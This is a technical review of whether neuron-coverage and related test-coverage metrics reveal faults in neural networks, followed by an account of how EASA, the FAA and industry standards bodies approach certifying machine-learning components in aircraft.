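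In *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks*, Usman, Sun and colleagues (2022) measured coverage of a small version of TaxiNet, a network that estimates an aircraft's position and angle relative to the runway centre line from camera pictures. About a third of the neurons stayed inactive on all 7,386 test pictures. They say that if a neuron is never covered, either the network doesn't need it and the developer can remove it, or the tests are inadequate. The developer can't tell from the coverage report which explanation is correct.

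If the search finds a realistic picture that activates the neuron, the tester may recognise in it a situation that the tests left out. If the search fails, the cause remains unknown. The program by Sun, Wu and colleagues records an obligation as failed when it exceeds its time limit, but a suitable input may still exist.

The other criteria raise the same difficulty in different forms:

| Criterion | What is uncovered | What the gap could mean |
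|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | A neuron that never exceeds the threshold | A missing test, an unnecessary neuron, or a threshold set too high |
| k-multisection | Part of a neuron's range | A missing kind of input, or simply too few tests |
| Boundary and strong activation | Values beyond the training range | Often nothing, since normal inputs should rarely produce them |
| Top-k | A neuron that is never among the strongest | Perhaps nothing, since weaker neurons also affect the result |
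| The four MC/DC variants | A pair with no demonstrated effect | A missing test, a weight near zero, or a combination of signs that cannot occur |
| Surprise coverage | A level of unfamiliarity | The tests are too much like the training data, or no relevant input is that unfamiliar |

If the threshold is above zero, an "uncovered" neuron may have affected the output in every test, which an unexecuted branch cannot do. Covering a neuron once or twice may also reveal little, so the tool that Usman and colleagues built also counts how many tests cover each item. A developer can use these counts to see where testing has been thin, but not to work out what the missing tests should contain.

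Surprise coverage comes closest to suggesting a remedy, because it concerns data, which developers can collect. But an empty interval shows only how unfamiliar the missing inputs are, so the tester still doesn't know whether to look for fog, a damaged sign or an unusual angle.

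## Whether neuron coverage reveals faults

A tester can seldom work out from an uncovered neuron which test is missing. Neuron coverage could still be a useful score if test sets with higher coverage exposed more faults. Researchers have tested this since 2017, first on networks that classify small images and more recently on language models. The early results favoured neuron coverage, but most of the later ones did not. The experiments differ in what they count as a fault, so tallying the results for and against would be misleading.

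### The first results

Pei and colleagues concluded in 2017 that neuron coverage measures the thoroughness of testing much better than code coverage does, mainly because high neuron coverage is harder to achieve. Ten pictures were enough to run all the code, but the 10,000 pictures in the standard test set for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, covered only 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons in three networks. They also found that a search rewarded for activating new neurons tended to produce pictures that differed more from the originals, pixel by pixel.

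Neither finding is about faults. A measure can be hard to satisfy for reasons unrelated to faults, and a picture can differ greatly from the original because the search has corrupted it. Neuron coverage can also be easy to achieve. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs brought it close to 100%, and adds that testers can still find new behaviour in unusual cases after reaching full coverage.

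When Ma and colleagues added adversarial examples to an existing test set, coverage rose. This suggested that their criteria respond to errors, but the additions also made the set larger, and any new pictures might have had the same effect.

Sun and colleagues argued from the definitions that their MC/DC variants are stronger than criteria that consider each neuron separately, which suggests that the variants require more tests. Experiments are needed to show whether the extra tests find more faults, as they were for MC/DC itself.

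### Was it the coverage or the search?

Many early methods looked for adversarial examples and tried to raise coverage at the same time. When such a method finds errors, trying to raise coverage may have contributed nothing.

*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) concluded from preliminary experiments that the faults earlier studies had credited to high coverage more likely came from the search for adversarial examples. The experiments found adversarial examples throughout the many small regions that criteria such as k-multisection coverage create, while natural images were very sparse there.

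If there are adversarial examples almost everywhere, a program that searches for them will succeed in whichever region it explores. Moving to a new region raises coverage, but the program could have found just as many errors by staying where it was. The paddle error on HETE-2 was different because any test that ran the faulty branch would have triggered it.

If most regions contain no picture that a camera would ever take, a tester can approach full coverage only by making artificial pictures. The finding reported in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) is another reason to doubt that neuron coverage reveals faults.

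### Raising coverage on purpose

In a larger study a year later, *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) modified two standard methods for making adversarial examples. They added a term that favors inputs that spread activity more evenly across a layer, which tends to activate more neurons. By changing the term's weight, they could make similar test sets with different amounts of neuron coverage.

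The researchers produced 2,095 test sets of 100 pictures each for eight networks. Four classified MNIST digits, two classified small colour photographs from CIFAR-10, and two steered a car. For each combination of network, method and activation threshold, the researchers calculated the correlation between coverage and three qualities of the test sets. They called a correlation strong if it was at least 0.7.

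| Quality of the test set | Strong positive correlation with coverage | Negative correlation with coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Share of pictures that fooled the network | 2 of 64 results | 33 of 64 |
| How natural the pictures looked | 1 of 64 | 44 of 64 |
| How evenly the network's answers were spread over the classes | 3 of 64 | 21 of 64 |

In one experiment on MNIST, researchers took 30 pictures of each digit, all of which the network classified correctly, and altered them to raise neuron coverage by about 40%. The share of pictures the network classified as "8" rose from 10% to 45%. Eights tend to activate more neurons than other digits, so making pictures look like eights to the network was an easy way to raise coverage.

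In the first row of the table, the average share of pictures that fooled the network fell from 65% to 35% as the weight on the new term rose from zero to its maximum. A search with two goals will usually do worse on the first as the second gets more weight, even if the second is sensible. The experiment is good evidence against using neuron coverage as a target when generating tests, but weaker evidence against using it to assess existing tests, which is how DO-178C uses structural coverage. Harel-Canada and colleagues did not call neuron coverage useless, but warned specifically against making it the objective.

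### Retraining on the tests

Developers often add the inputs that a network gets wrong to its training data and retrain it. Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020) used this practice in *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality* to check whether tests that raise coverage also lead to better networks. They generated tests with DeepHunter, a program that randomly alters pictures, such as by rotating, blurring or brightening them, and uses coverage to decide which ones to keep. As the team added more of these pictures, coverage rose but the quality of the retrained networks did not rise with it.

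Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, repeated the study with a larger network and an additional collection of satellite images, and confirmed the result. Among the altered pictures that a network got wrong, they also compared those that covered new neurons with those that did not. If coverage identifies the more valuable tests, retraining on the first group should produce better networks than retraining on the second.

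The retrained networks showed no statistically significant difference on any of the 11 measures. The lowest p-value was 0.079, above the usual limit of 0.05. The experiment could have missed a small difference, so this doesn't prove that the two groups of pictures were equally valuable. But the comparison is fairer than most, because both groups contained only pictures that the network had got wrong.

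Yang and colleagues also confirmed that gradient searches aimed directly at errors fooled the networks significantly more often than DeepHunter did. However, the two approaches found different errors. Retraining on the gradient-based pictures made the networks slightly worse at handling DeepHunter's pictures. Such retraining also failed to remove DeepHunter's errors when the researchers limited DeepHunter to changing brightness, contrast and individual pixels, so its ability to rotate and blur pictures does not fully explain the difference.

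Blur and tilt are more realistic problems for an aircraft camera than precisely calculated changes to pixels, so a method that finds fewer errors could still find more of the ones that matter. But DeepHunter may be useful because of its rotations and blurs, which a tester can apply without measuring coverage.

### Test sets of equal size

Usman and colleagues avoided the problem of larger test sets by replacing pictures instead of adding them. They measured 14 versions of the criteria on MNIST networks in three experiments:

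- They made sets of 800 pictures that contained between one and ten different digits.
- They replaced up to 10% of a set of 1,000 pictures with adversarial examples.
- They trained a network with a hidden fault, then replaced up to 10% of 1,000 ordinary pictures with ones that set it off.

To create the fault, researchers added a small white square to the corner of 600 of the 60,000 training pictures and trained the network to answer "7" whenever the square appeared. The network classified 98.6% of ordinary test pictures correctly but only 10.4% of pictures with the square.

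This experiment is closer than the others to the purpose of structural coverage in DO-178C. The response to the square is unintended behaviour because no requirement specifies it, and a tester working from the requirements would have no reason to draw a white square on a test picture.

| Criterion | More kinds of digit | More adversarial examples | More pictures with the square |
|---|---|---|---|
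| k-multisection (k = 10 or 1,000) | Rose | Rose | Rose |
| Boundary and strong activation | Rose | Rose | Rose |
| Top-k (k = 1,000) | Rose | Rose | Rose |
| Top-k (k = 10) | Rose | Rose | Fell |
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0 | Always 100% | No clear change | Always 100% |
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.2 or 0.75 | Rose | No clear change | No clear change |
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.5 | Rose | Rose | Fell |
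| Sign-sign | Always 0% | Rose | Always 0% |
| Sign-value | Always 0% | Rose | Fell |
| Value-sign | Rose | Rose | Fell |
| Value-value | Rose | No clear change | Always 100% |

The MC/DC variants did badly on the hidden fault. Sign-sign coverage was zero with or without the square. Usman and colleagues applied these variants to groups of neurons instead of single neurons to keep the calculation manageable, so the results may not hold for the original definitions.

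The boundary criteria did better. When 100 of the 1,000 pictures contained the square, one neuron exceeded its training range about 65 times on average, compared with once for the ordinary pictures. This neuron would be a good place to start looking for the fault.

But Usman and colleagues knew about the white square and had put it in the tests. A tester who didn't know would have seen boundary coverage close to zero, which is normal for a healthy network. Across the five networks they measured on standard test sets, it was never above 6%. The low figure would have given the tester no reason to add a white square or do anything else in particular. On HETE-2, testers saw the coverage gap before anyone knew about the error, and it led them to the faulty line.

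The network's accuracy also revealed the fault once the tests included pictures with the square. It fell from 98.5% to 89.6% as the share of these pictures rose to 10%, and adversarial examples had a similar effect. Coverage was more informative in the experiment with different digits. Accuracy there stayed between about 96% and 97.5% and did not reveal that some sets contained only one digit, although the tester could also have found this by counting how often each digit appeared.

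### A criterion without thresholds

Yuan and colleagues proposed a criterion called neural coverage (NLC) in 2023 to avoid choosing a threshold or a number of sections. It measures how widely the outputs of the neurons in a layer vary, and how they vary together, then sums the results across all layers. In their experiments, it performed better than the earlier criteria.

Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting “Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing”*, question whether NLC is a coverage criterion at all. (Two of them, Kim and Yoo, helped invent surprise coverage.) Their main objection is that adding tests can lower the score. Suppose two tests give a neuron the values +10 and −10, for a variance of 100. Adding two tests that give +5 and −5 lowers the variance to 62.5, even though the larger set exercises everything the smaller one did and more.

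Yuan and colleagues dealt with this by ignoring any test that would lower the score, but that makes the final score depend on the order of the tests. In the example, starting with +5 and −5 leads to a final score of 62.5, while starting with +10 and −10 leads to 100. Kim and colleagues shuffled real test sets 20 times to measure the effect. For networks that classify photographs from the large ImageNet collection, the lowest score was between 7.5% and 10.4% below the highest, depending on the network.

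NLC also has no maximum, so a developer can't tell when to stop testing. Although it is supposed to reflect every layer, the last layer contributed more than 89% of the total in all the networks that Kim and colleagues examined.

These problems are serious for certification because a developer and a regulator who run the same tests need to get the same result, and an objective must specify how much coverage is enough. The older criteria meet both needs because they divide the outputs into a fixed number of regions, but the boundaries of those regions are arbitrary. Kim and colleagues suggest that a continuous measure without this defect may be possible, for example one based on volume, but they don't offer one.

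### What should count as a better test set?

To compare criteria, Yuan and colleagues first had to decide which test sets deserved higher scores. They assumed, for example, that 10,000 real pictures should score higher than 10,000 noisy copies of 100 pictures, and that a set of adversarial examples should score higher than the ordinary test set. Kim and colleagues dispute both assumptions.

People and networks can disagree about which pictures are similar. In one comparison of neuron activity patterns, noisy copies of 100 randomly chosen pictures kept much of the variety of the full test set, but noisy copies of 100 pictures from a single cluster did not. The noisy copies are probably still a poor test set for most purposes, but the example shows that researchers can't call one set more diverse than another without saying how they measure diversity.

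The second assumption is more important, because most experiments on neuron coverage rely on something like it. Kim and colleagues reply that coverage is not the same as the ability to reveal faults. In ordinary software, one test that makes a program crash usually covers less code than a hundred tests that pass. Likewise, a test set of only adversarial examples may find many errors while leaving normal operation largely untested.

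An adversarial example may not be a fault in the relevant sense. It shows the network misreading a picture that a person would read correctly, which is a real failure for a system that an attacker might target. But an attacker normally has to calculate the changes for a particular network, and they are unlikely to occur by chance. Whether a runway sign reader has to withstand adversarial examples depends on its requirements and its operational design domain. If these don't include deliberate attacks, a criterion could fail to detect adversarial examples and still be useful.

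Mistakes in development are a better model of what certification tries to catch. In a small initial study, Kim and colleagues used 101 versions of a CIFAR-10 network with such mistakes deliberately introduced. The ordinary test set exposed 44 of the faulty versions. A version of the test set with small adversarial changes that didn't alter the original network's answers exposed 46. Yuan and colleagues had assumed that such changes made a weak test set. A difference of two is too small to show that the altered pictures are better, but it counts against treating them as obviously worse. Kim and colleagues recommend wider use of introduced faults because no comprehensive collection of real ones exists yet.

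They also suggest comparing test sets that each contain all of the previous one, so that nobody can dispute which is stronger. This would bring back the problem of size, because the score on every well-behaved criterion rises or stays level as the set grows. Researchers would therefore have to compare the increase in the score with the number of additional faults found.

Studies that look for a correlation between coverage and robustness have a different weakness, which is that robustness is a property of the network, while coverage is supposed to describe the tests. A thorough set of tests for a bad network should have high coverage and many failures, so there is no reason to expect coverage to correlate with robustness. Retraining the network on the tests doesn't entirely avoid this problem, because it measures how useful the tests are as training data rather than how well they reveal faults.

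A more relevant experiment would start with networks that contain realistic development faults and with tests written from the requirements. One team would investigate the coverage gaps, and another would spend the same time writing more tests without seeing the gaps. The researchers would then compare how many additional faults each team found. None of the studies described here did this. Supporters of neuron coverage can fairly say that the negative experiments have not tested it in its proper role, but they have no experiment of this kind showing that it helps find faults.

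### Language models

In a language model, it is unclear what counts as a neuron's output. A model such as Llama-2 processes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and produces its answer one token at a time, so every neuron has many values for a single test.

*LeCov* (2024) argues that the older criteria are inadequate because they do not account for how neuron activity changes during an answer. It proposes three criteria, the first of which counts a neuron as covered if it activates at any point while the model generates text. The second requires the neuron to be among the k most active in its layer at some point, and the third requires it to activate more than a chosen number of times. The first should be easier to satisfy with long answers, since each additional token gives every neuron another chance to activate.

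Ren and colleagues used a simpler method, averaging each neuron's values over all the tokens. This makes large experiments practical, but a neuron's strong response to one word in a long passage may hardly change its average. Their October 2026 study is the most extensive of the recent studies described here. Its main results come from BERT, T5 and Llama-2. The largest of these models has 7 billion parameters and dates from 2023. The tasks included judging the sentiment of a review, sorting news stories and translating text.

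The first experiment addressed the old doubt about adversarial examples. Ren and colleagues started with 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly. They then added either 5,000 altered versions that the model still classified correctly or 5,000 that it misclassified. The alterations were often tiny, such as misspelling "medicine" as "medicwne".

Adding texts with harmless alterations raised coverage by almost the same amount as adding texts with alterations that caused errors. For Llama-2 and similar models, boundary coverage rose by 21.6 percentage points with the harmless alterations and by 22.1 points with the others. The difference averaged less than half a point across all the criteria and types of model. Many of the differences were statistically significant, so coverage seems to respond very slightly to errors. But a tester who saw coverage rise by 22 points could not tell from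 that whether the new texts had revealed 5,000 errors or none.

The criteria were better at measuring variety. In about four out of five comparisons, they ranked a varied set of texts highest, followed by the larger and then the smaller of two sets made by slightly altering a few texts. NLC was the least consistent. However, Ren and colleagues took this expected order from Yuan and colleagues, so the objection about who decides which set is more diverse applies here too. In a second, more convincing test, texts from two categories usually had higher coverage than the same number from one category, and the full expected order held in 30 of 33 cases.

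Ren and colleagues also used coverage to guide a search for errors. The program made small changes to texts, such as replacing a word with a synonym, and kept a changed text for further alteration if it raised coverage. The table shows how many of 10,000 generated texts made the models give a wrong classification:

| Guidance | Texts that caused errors | Additional time |
|---|---|---|
| None (random changes) | 1,589 | None |
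| Neuron coverage | 1,604 | 97 seconds |
| Boundary coverage | 1,815 | 115 seconds |
| Strong activation coverage | 1,801 | 157 seconds |
| All three | 2,045 | 265 seconds |

The search found 29% more errors with all three criteria than random changes did, a worthwhile gain for about four and a half minutes of computing. The combined guidance also reduced the quality of the models' translations and summaries more than random changes did, but it took more than two hours. Basic neuron coverage made almost no difference to the number of classification errors.

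Part of the gain may come from altering the same text more than once. As Ren and colleagues describe the experiment, the random method altered only the original texts, while the guided search could alter a text again after keeping it. Several changes are more likely to cause an error than one. Comparing the guided search with a random search that also kept some altered texts and changed them again would show how much of the improvement came from coverage.

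The study provides no evidence about the MC/DC variants. Ren and colleagues left out sign-sign coverage because it requires comparing every test with every other, so the amount of computation grows with the square of the number of tests. They also didn't test for the failures that people worry about most in chatbots, such as dangerous advice or responses to hostile prompts.

### Uses in debugging, data selection and certification

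Debugging is the least demanding use of a coverage criterion. If a coverage-guided search finds an input that a network gets wrong, the developer can check the error directly, whether or not coverage was a good reason to look there. The results for language models give some support for this use, but in the image experiments, gradient-based methods found errors more efficiently.

Coverage can also help a developer choose data. If there is only enough money to label a small part of a large collection, Ren and colleagues suggest choosing a subset with high coverage to capture more of its variety. But on one MNIST network, Usman and colleagues reached the maximum neuron coverage and top-k coverage with 10% of the test set, while the remaining images continued to reach new ranges of neuron outputs. A developer who used basic neuron coverage to shorten the test set would have discarded those images.

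Certification depends on a much stronger inference, that if the tests meet a coverage target and pass, serious unintended behaviour is unlikely to remain. The experiments don't support that inference for any of the criteria, and they don't provide a basis for choosing the target. In Usman and colleagues' measurements, the same 10,000 pictures gave one MNIST network 100% neuron coverage with a threshold of zero and 24% with a threshold of 0.75.

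Better criteria may not solve this. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) points out that high neuron coverage means the tests exercised many of the features the network learned in training, which may only show that the test set shares the training set's biases. Suppose the developers of the runway sign reader collected no pictures of signs partly covered by snow. The network may then have no neurons that respond to snow on a sign, and a test set without snow could cover every neuron.

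## What regulators and standards bodies ask for instead

Aviation regulators have not made neuron coverage a condition of approval. EASA looks for evidence that the data and tests cover the conditions in which the network will operate. The FAA has so far agreed with individual applicants on what evidence they need to provide. Bezzecchi and colleagues call the European approach top-down and the American one bottom-up. Both regulators still apply the existing rules to the inference code, and neither has started with software at the two strictest design assurance levels.

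### Learning assurance

EASA set out its expectations in a concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, and published the second issue in March 2024. The paper isn't binding, but EASA can apply it to a project through a certification review item, a document that records how the project will handle a particular issue. Level 1 systems assist a person and Level 2 systems work alongside one. These levels describe how work is divided between person and machine, and are unrelated to the lettered design assurance levels.

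The paper's main idea is learning assurance, the planned and systematic work of showing, with adequate confidence, that errors in a learning process have been found and corrected. The finished component must reach a stated level of performance, handle inputs that were not in its training data, and withstand adverse conditions. Ordinary development assurance has a similar aim but deals mainly with errors in requirements, design and code. Learning assurance adds a great deal of work on data.

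For the runway sign reader, the process would go roughly as follows:

1. The developer lists the parameters of the ODD, such as distance, angle and lighting, and gives each one a range. Experts review the list.
2. The developer sets requirements for the data, including their accuracy, their origin and how well they represent the ODD.
3. The developer collects and labels pictures, then divides them into three sets: one for training, one for tuning the settings and one for the final test.
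4. After training, the developer measures the model's performance on the test set and tests it against its requirements. Other tests check its response to small disturbances, such as camera noise, and to adverse conditions, such as fog.
5. Programmers convert the trained model into a version that runs on the aircraft's computer, and the developer tests that version too.
6. The developer confirms that all this verification was complete.

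EASA warns that the final test set may no longer be valid if a poor result leads the developer to correct the data or change the training, and that the developer may then need a new one. Dmitriev and colleagues faced this problem when they studied their network's failures on the test pictures and retrained it. For less critical uses, EASA may relax the rules on independent test data, for example by tolerating some overlap between the sets.

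### Coverage of the operating conditions

Step 6 takes over the role of structural coverage. EASA calls it "verification of verification" and intends it to support confidence that the model has no unintended behaviour. DO-248C describes the purpose of structural coverage in much the same way. The step has three objectives:

| Objective | What the developer must confirm | Coverage that EASA expects to see |
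|---|---|---|
| DM-08 | The ODD and the data sets are appropriate | The test data cover the whole ODD |
| LM-16 | Verification of the trained model is complete | Tests cover the requirements and all pairs of ODD parameters, and checks of stability cover the whole ODD |
| IMP-12 | Verification of the complete component is complete | Tests cover the requirements and all pairs of ODD parameters |

The evidence for LM-16 follows the pattern of DO-178C. Both require developers to show that the test procedures and results are correct, that any discrepancies are explained, and that the tests cover the requirements. DO-178C also requires the tests to cover the structure of the code, whereas EASA requires them to cover the operational design domain (ODD).

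Covering all pairs of parameters means testing the two parameters in each pair together, for example the longest distances with the widest angles. These tests could still miss a fault that appears only when three parameters combine, such as when a distant sign is seen at a wide angle in poor light.

Developers have more freedom here than they do with MC/DC. LM-16 itself requires only that they confirm that the verification of the trained model is complete. The coverage items are in a separate list of "anticipated" means of compliance, so a developer could propose something else. The MC/DC target at Level A is 100%, but EASA gives no figure for how densely the test data must fill the ODD. It asks for "the necessary level of completeness and representativeness", and the developer and the regulator have to work out what that means for each project.

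### Gaps that the new objectives can reveal

Gaps in ODD coverage are easier to fix than gaps in neuron coverage. If the test set has no pictures of distant signs at wide angles, the developer knows which pictures to collect. Engineers can usually trace an unexecuted branch to a cause and fix it too, but this usually isn't possible with an inactive neuron.

The weakness of measuring test coverage against the ODD is that the same people write the ODD and the requirements. Structural coverage is useful because it compares the tests with the code, which the testers did not work from. On HETE-2, coverage analysis revealed a switch between operating modes that was in the code but not in the specification. If the developers of the sign reader leave snow out of the ODD, the tests can cover the whole ODD without including any snowy pictures.

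The network that Usman and colleagues trained to output "7" whenever an image contained a white square has a similar problem. An ODD for handwritten digits might include the thickness and slant of the strokes, but nobody would think to include white squares. Tests could therefore cover every pair of the ODD's parameters without triggering the fault.

Work on other objectives in the concept paper might uncover it. EASA wants developers to look for errors and unwanted bias in the data, and a reviewer might notice that 600 training pictures had a white square and the label "7". Robustness tests must include cases that don't come from the requirements but might affect the model's behaviour. EASA also expects developers to study how the model reaches its results, partly to support the claim that it has no unintended functions. The component's requirements must also cover detecting unfamiliar inputs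 in service.

These measures are sensible, and reviewing the data is probably the most promising for this fault, because the fault began there. But none of them includes a criterion for when to stop searching for hidden behaviour. In structural coverage, an unexecuted branch shows that something remains unexamined, and the guidance has no equivalent.

### Performance on new inputs

Even a large test set contains only a tiny fraction of the pictures a camera could take. Objective LM-04 therefore asks for a numerical limit on how much worse the model could perform in service than in development. One formula that EASA gives is:

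gap < √[(d × ln(2m/d) + ln(1/δ)) / m]

The gap is the difference between the error rate on the training data and that expected on new data. The number of training examples is m, and δ is the accepted probability that the limit does not hold. The VC dimension, d, measures how complicated a pattern this type of model can fit.

The formula requires very large amounts of training data for large networks. For a VC dimension of one million, keeping the gap to one percentage point or less would take about 124 billion training examples. By comparison, Dmitriev and colleagues trained their first sign reader on about 275 pictures. EASA acknowledges that such limits are often too large to be useful without an unreasonable amount of data.

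A developer can instead use the test results to calculate a limit on the error rate that doesn't depend on how complicated the model is. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 23,000 independent test pictures are enough to show, with 99% confidence, that the true error rate is at most one percentage point above the measured one. This is far more practical, though still a lot of pictures to collect and label for one aircraft function.

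Like the bound for the helicopter weight estimator, either limit assumes representative data and applies only to average performance. The performance limit estimates how often the model will be wrong overall, and the coverage objectives complement it by making the developer test unusual parts of the ODD.

### The inference code

DO-178C still applies to the ordinary software around the model. Objective IMP-05 requires suitable development assurance for the software and hardware that run the model, and for aircraft software EASA expects developers to follow AMC 20-115D, which accepts DO-178C. Developers must therefore still meet the code coverage criteria for their design assurance level, although one or two input images may be enough to meet them.

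EASA expects to add to the software guidance on some points, such as memory management. It also wants new guidance for graphics processors and other specialised AI chips, because operations on them can interfere with one another in complicated ways and vary in timing.

Developers must also check that the model still behaves as it should after it is converted for the aircraft. This would catch problems like the rounding difference in the helicopter weight estimator. Developers who buy a model with functions the aircraft does not need must deactivate those functions, much like deactivated code in DO-178C.

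### Where the European rules stand

EASA is turning its guidance into regulation, partly because the European Union's AI Act requires it to align aviation rules with the Act. It published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025 (EASA, 2026). The proposal's main subjects are AI assurance, human factors and ethics, according to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025).

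The proposal covers only systems that assist people or work with them, the same ones covered in the 2024 concept paper. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported that the consultation closed in March 2026 and that EASA had not published its responses as of September. A second proposal will adapt the general framework to particular areas of aviation. EASA's plan for this phase runs until 2027, according to Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*.

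In June 2026, EASA also published a proposed third issue of the concept paper and invited comments until 12 August. The new issue adds Level 3, in which a person may supervise from a distance or not at all. It also adds reinforcement learning, where a model learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which reasons from explicit knowledge.

An unsigned summary of its opening chapters, *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), reports that EASA describes the stated operating conditions as a "proxy" for traceability. A developer who can't trace an output to a requirement can at least show that it occurred under conditions the system was designed to handle. This is weaker than traceability in ordinary software, because an output can be wrong even when it occurs well within those conditions.

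According to the summary, EASA could also lower a system's required assurance level by one step if the system makes flying safer overall, though not for the most catastrophic failure conditions. If EASA adopts this, a function that would have been Level B might need only Level C, so its code would need statement coverage but not decision coverage.

Neither proposal is final, so the wording and numbering of the coverage objectives could still change. For now, applicants work from the 2024 issue and whatever they agree with EASA for their own project.

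### The draft industry standard

Regulators rely on industry committees for much of the detail, as they did with DO-178C. EUROCAE and SAE International, an American standards organisation, set up a joint committee on AI in 2019. It began by examining why the existing standards were inadequate. The committee published that analysis in 2021 in SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*.

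The committee has since been writing a standard for machine learning, numbered ED-324 by EUROCAE and ARP6983 by SAE. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes it as the first international standard on best practice for developing and certifying AI in aircraft and ground equipment.

*ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by SAE International and EUROCAE to an FAA meeting, gives the scope of the standard's seventh draft. The draft applies to crewed and uncrewed aircraft and to air traffic management, but excludes information security and human factors. The model must learn from labelled examples and must not continue to learn in service. Developers must still carry out a functional hazard assessment, and they can't use the standard if the assessment calls for an assurance level above C.

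The draft treats the model and the processing of its data as a single unit, called the machine learning constituent. This unit sits between the aircraft system and the individual software and hardware items, which still follow their own standards. Bezzecchi and colleagues, describing the draft as it stood in 2025, explain that verification covers the data sets, the description of how the developer processes the data, and the trained model, each of which has to meet its requirements.

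Programmers then implement the model under DO-178C. Testing the pieces of software separately can't show whether the implementation still matches the trained model, so the developer checks this after putting the pieces together. The objectives vary with the design assurance level, so a Level C model needs more evidence than a Level D one.

According to the presentation, safety in machine learning is "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance", and a deployed model is software that is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. These statements are compatible only if "correct" means that the model makes no more errors than its requirements allow. A network that misread one sign in a hundred could be correct in this sense, whereas a conventional program that did the same would have a bug to find and fix. The system around the network would have to handle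 the errors.

Publication has taken longer than the committee planned. The first SAE ballot closed in April 2025 and produced about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE opened its own consultation that August. At the time, the committee hoped to publish in June 2026. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed the standard as a draft, with a target date of 31 December. Worked examples and guidance on using the standard should follow in 2027.

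The delay matters to EASA, which wants to use the standard to support its new rules. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA also wants the standard to still apply to both aircraft and air traffic management, and to reflect a wide range of industry experience. If the two regulators don't accept the same standard, manufacturers may have to certify a network twice.

### The FAA's case-by-case approach

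The FAA published a roadmap for AI safety in 2024 but has not written detailed rules. It prefers to use existing procedures where they work, start with less critical functions, and learn from actual applications. Like the industry draft, the roadmap distinguishes models that have finished learning from those that continue to learn, and the first approvals will be for finished models.

When existing guidance doesn't fit a new technology, the FAA can settle the matter in an issue paper, which records the problem and the agreed means of compliance. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins Aerospace, describe an issue paper for a Collins neural network that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. The network replaces an algorithm that needed much more computing power. Collins chose the network as a trial because the pilot can ignore its advice, which made it Level D.

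Collins sent the FAA a description of the network, its operational design domain (ODD), and its training data and process, along with test results showing that the network met its requirements. The two sides then agreed how this evidence could satisfy the rules, and the FAA approved the issue paper. The FAA made no concessions, even though the network was only a small part of a larger system.

The case shows that a neural network can get through the American process, but it is little evidence of how to replace MC/DC. Level D software needs no structural coverage, so Collins and the FAA did not need a substitute for it.

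The network was also relatively easy to test, because it stands in for an existing algorithm that the developer can presumably use to calculate the right answer for any input. EASA's concept paper calls such networks surrogate models and makes an exception for them, allowing all their test data to come from an accurate existing model. A network that reads signs doesn't replace an existing algorithm, so people have to label its pictures.

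In meetings with industry, the FAA has listed six characteristics that show whether a trained model can reliably meet its requirements:

| Characteristic | What it describes |
|---|---|
| Precision | How closely the model's outputs match the expected outputs in the data |
| Behaviour | What the model does inside its ODD (intended behaviour) and outside it (unintended behaviour) |
| Expected error | A statistical estimate of the model's error in use |
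| Level of confidence | A statistical measure of how good the model's calculation is |
| Sensitivity | How much the output changes when the input changes slightly |
| Data completeness | Whether the data cover all valid inputs |

The FAA expects applicants to write requirements for each characteristic and show that the deployed system meets them. None of the characteristics concerns which neurons the tests activate.

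Its definition of unintended behaviour is narrower than the usual one because it includes only what the model does outside its ODD. This is convenient for developers because a monitor can reject inputs outside the ODD, as the one in the helicopter weight estimator does. But a hidden response to a white square on an otherwise ordinary picture would count as intended behaviour if the picture was inside the ODD. The response would appear, if at all, as a slightly higher expected error.

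### Overarching Properties

The FAA has also supported research into a different way of approving systems. Holloway, the NASA engineer who helped reconstruct the reasoning behind DO-178C, explained it in *Understanding the Overarching Properties* (2019). Instead of meeting a long list of objectives, a developer would show that a system has three properties:

- **Intent:** the defined behaviour is a correct and complete account of what people want the system to do.
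- **Correctness:** the system does what the definition requires, under foreseeable operating conditions.
- **Innocuity:** any part of the system that the definition doesn't require has no unacceptable effect.

Structural coverage helps to establish innocuity in ordinary software. A developer using this approach would be free to establish it another way, so the lack of a meaningful MC/DC for neural networks would not automatically prevent approval.

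The properties remove the obligation to use a particular method, but the developer would still need evidence, and the properties don't supply another method for producing it. In a conventional program, an engineer can point to a function that no requirement calls for and show that it never runs, but nobody can say which of a network's weights the defined behaviour requires.

### Should regulators judge the process or the model?

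According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA has a more basic concern that the draft standard puts too much emphasis on how developers build a model and too little on evaluating the finished model.

DO-178C also relies heavily on process, but it uses traceability to connect that process to the finished software. A reviewer can't use a record of careful training to make the same connection to a neural network's weights.

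The motorway networks of Cheng and colleagues, for example, learned from the same data but varied widely in how dangerous their suggested manoeuvres could be. Documents describing the data and the training would not have shown which networks were safest.

EASA's concept paper covers part of this problem by requiring developers to provide evidence that training gives reproducible results, and to analyse how sensitive the outcome is to factors such as random starting weights and changes in the data. Developers who did this properly for the motorway networks would discover the variation, but they would still have to examine each network to learn which one was safe.

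Examining the finished model has limits too. Test results are only as reliable as the test data, and examining the model can't show whether the developer collected those data carefully. The FAA's own list includes data completeness, which is partly a question about process. Testing alone also can't establish the low failure rates that aviation requires. To show with 95% confidence that a failure happens less than once in a billion flight hours, a developer would need about three billion hours of representative testing without that failure.

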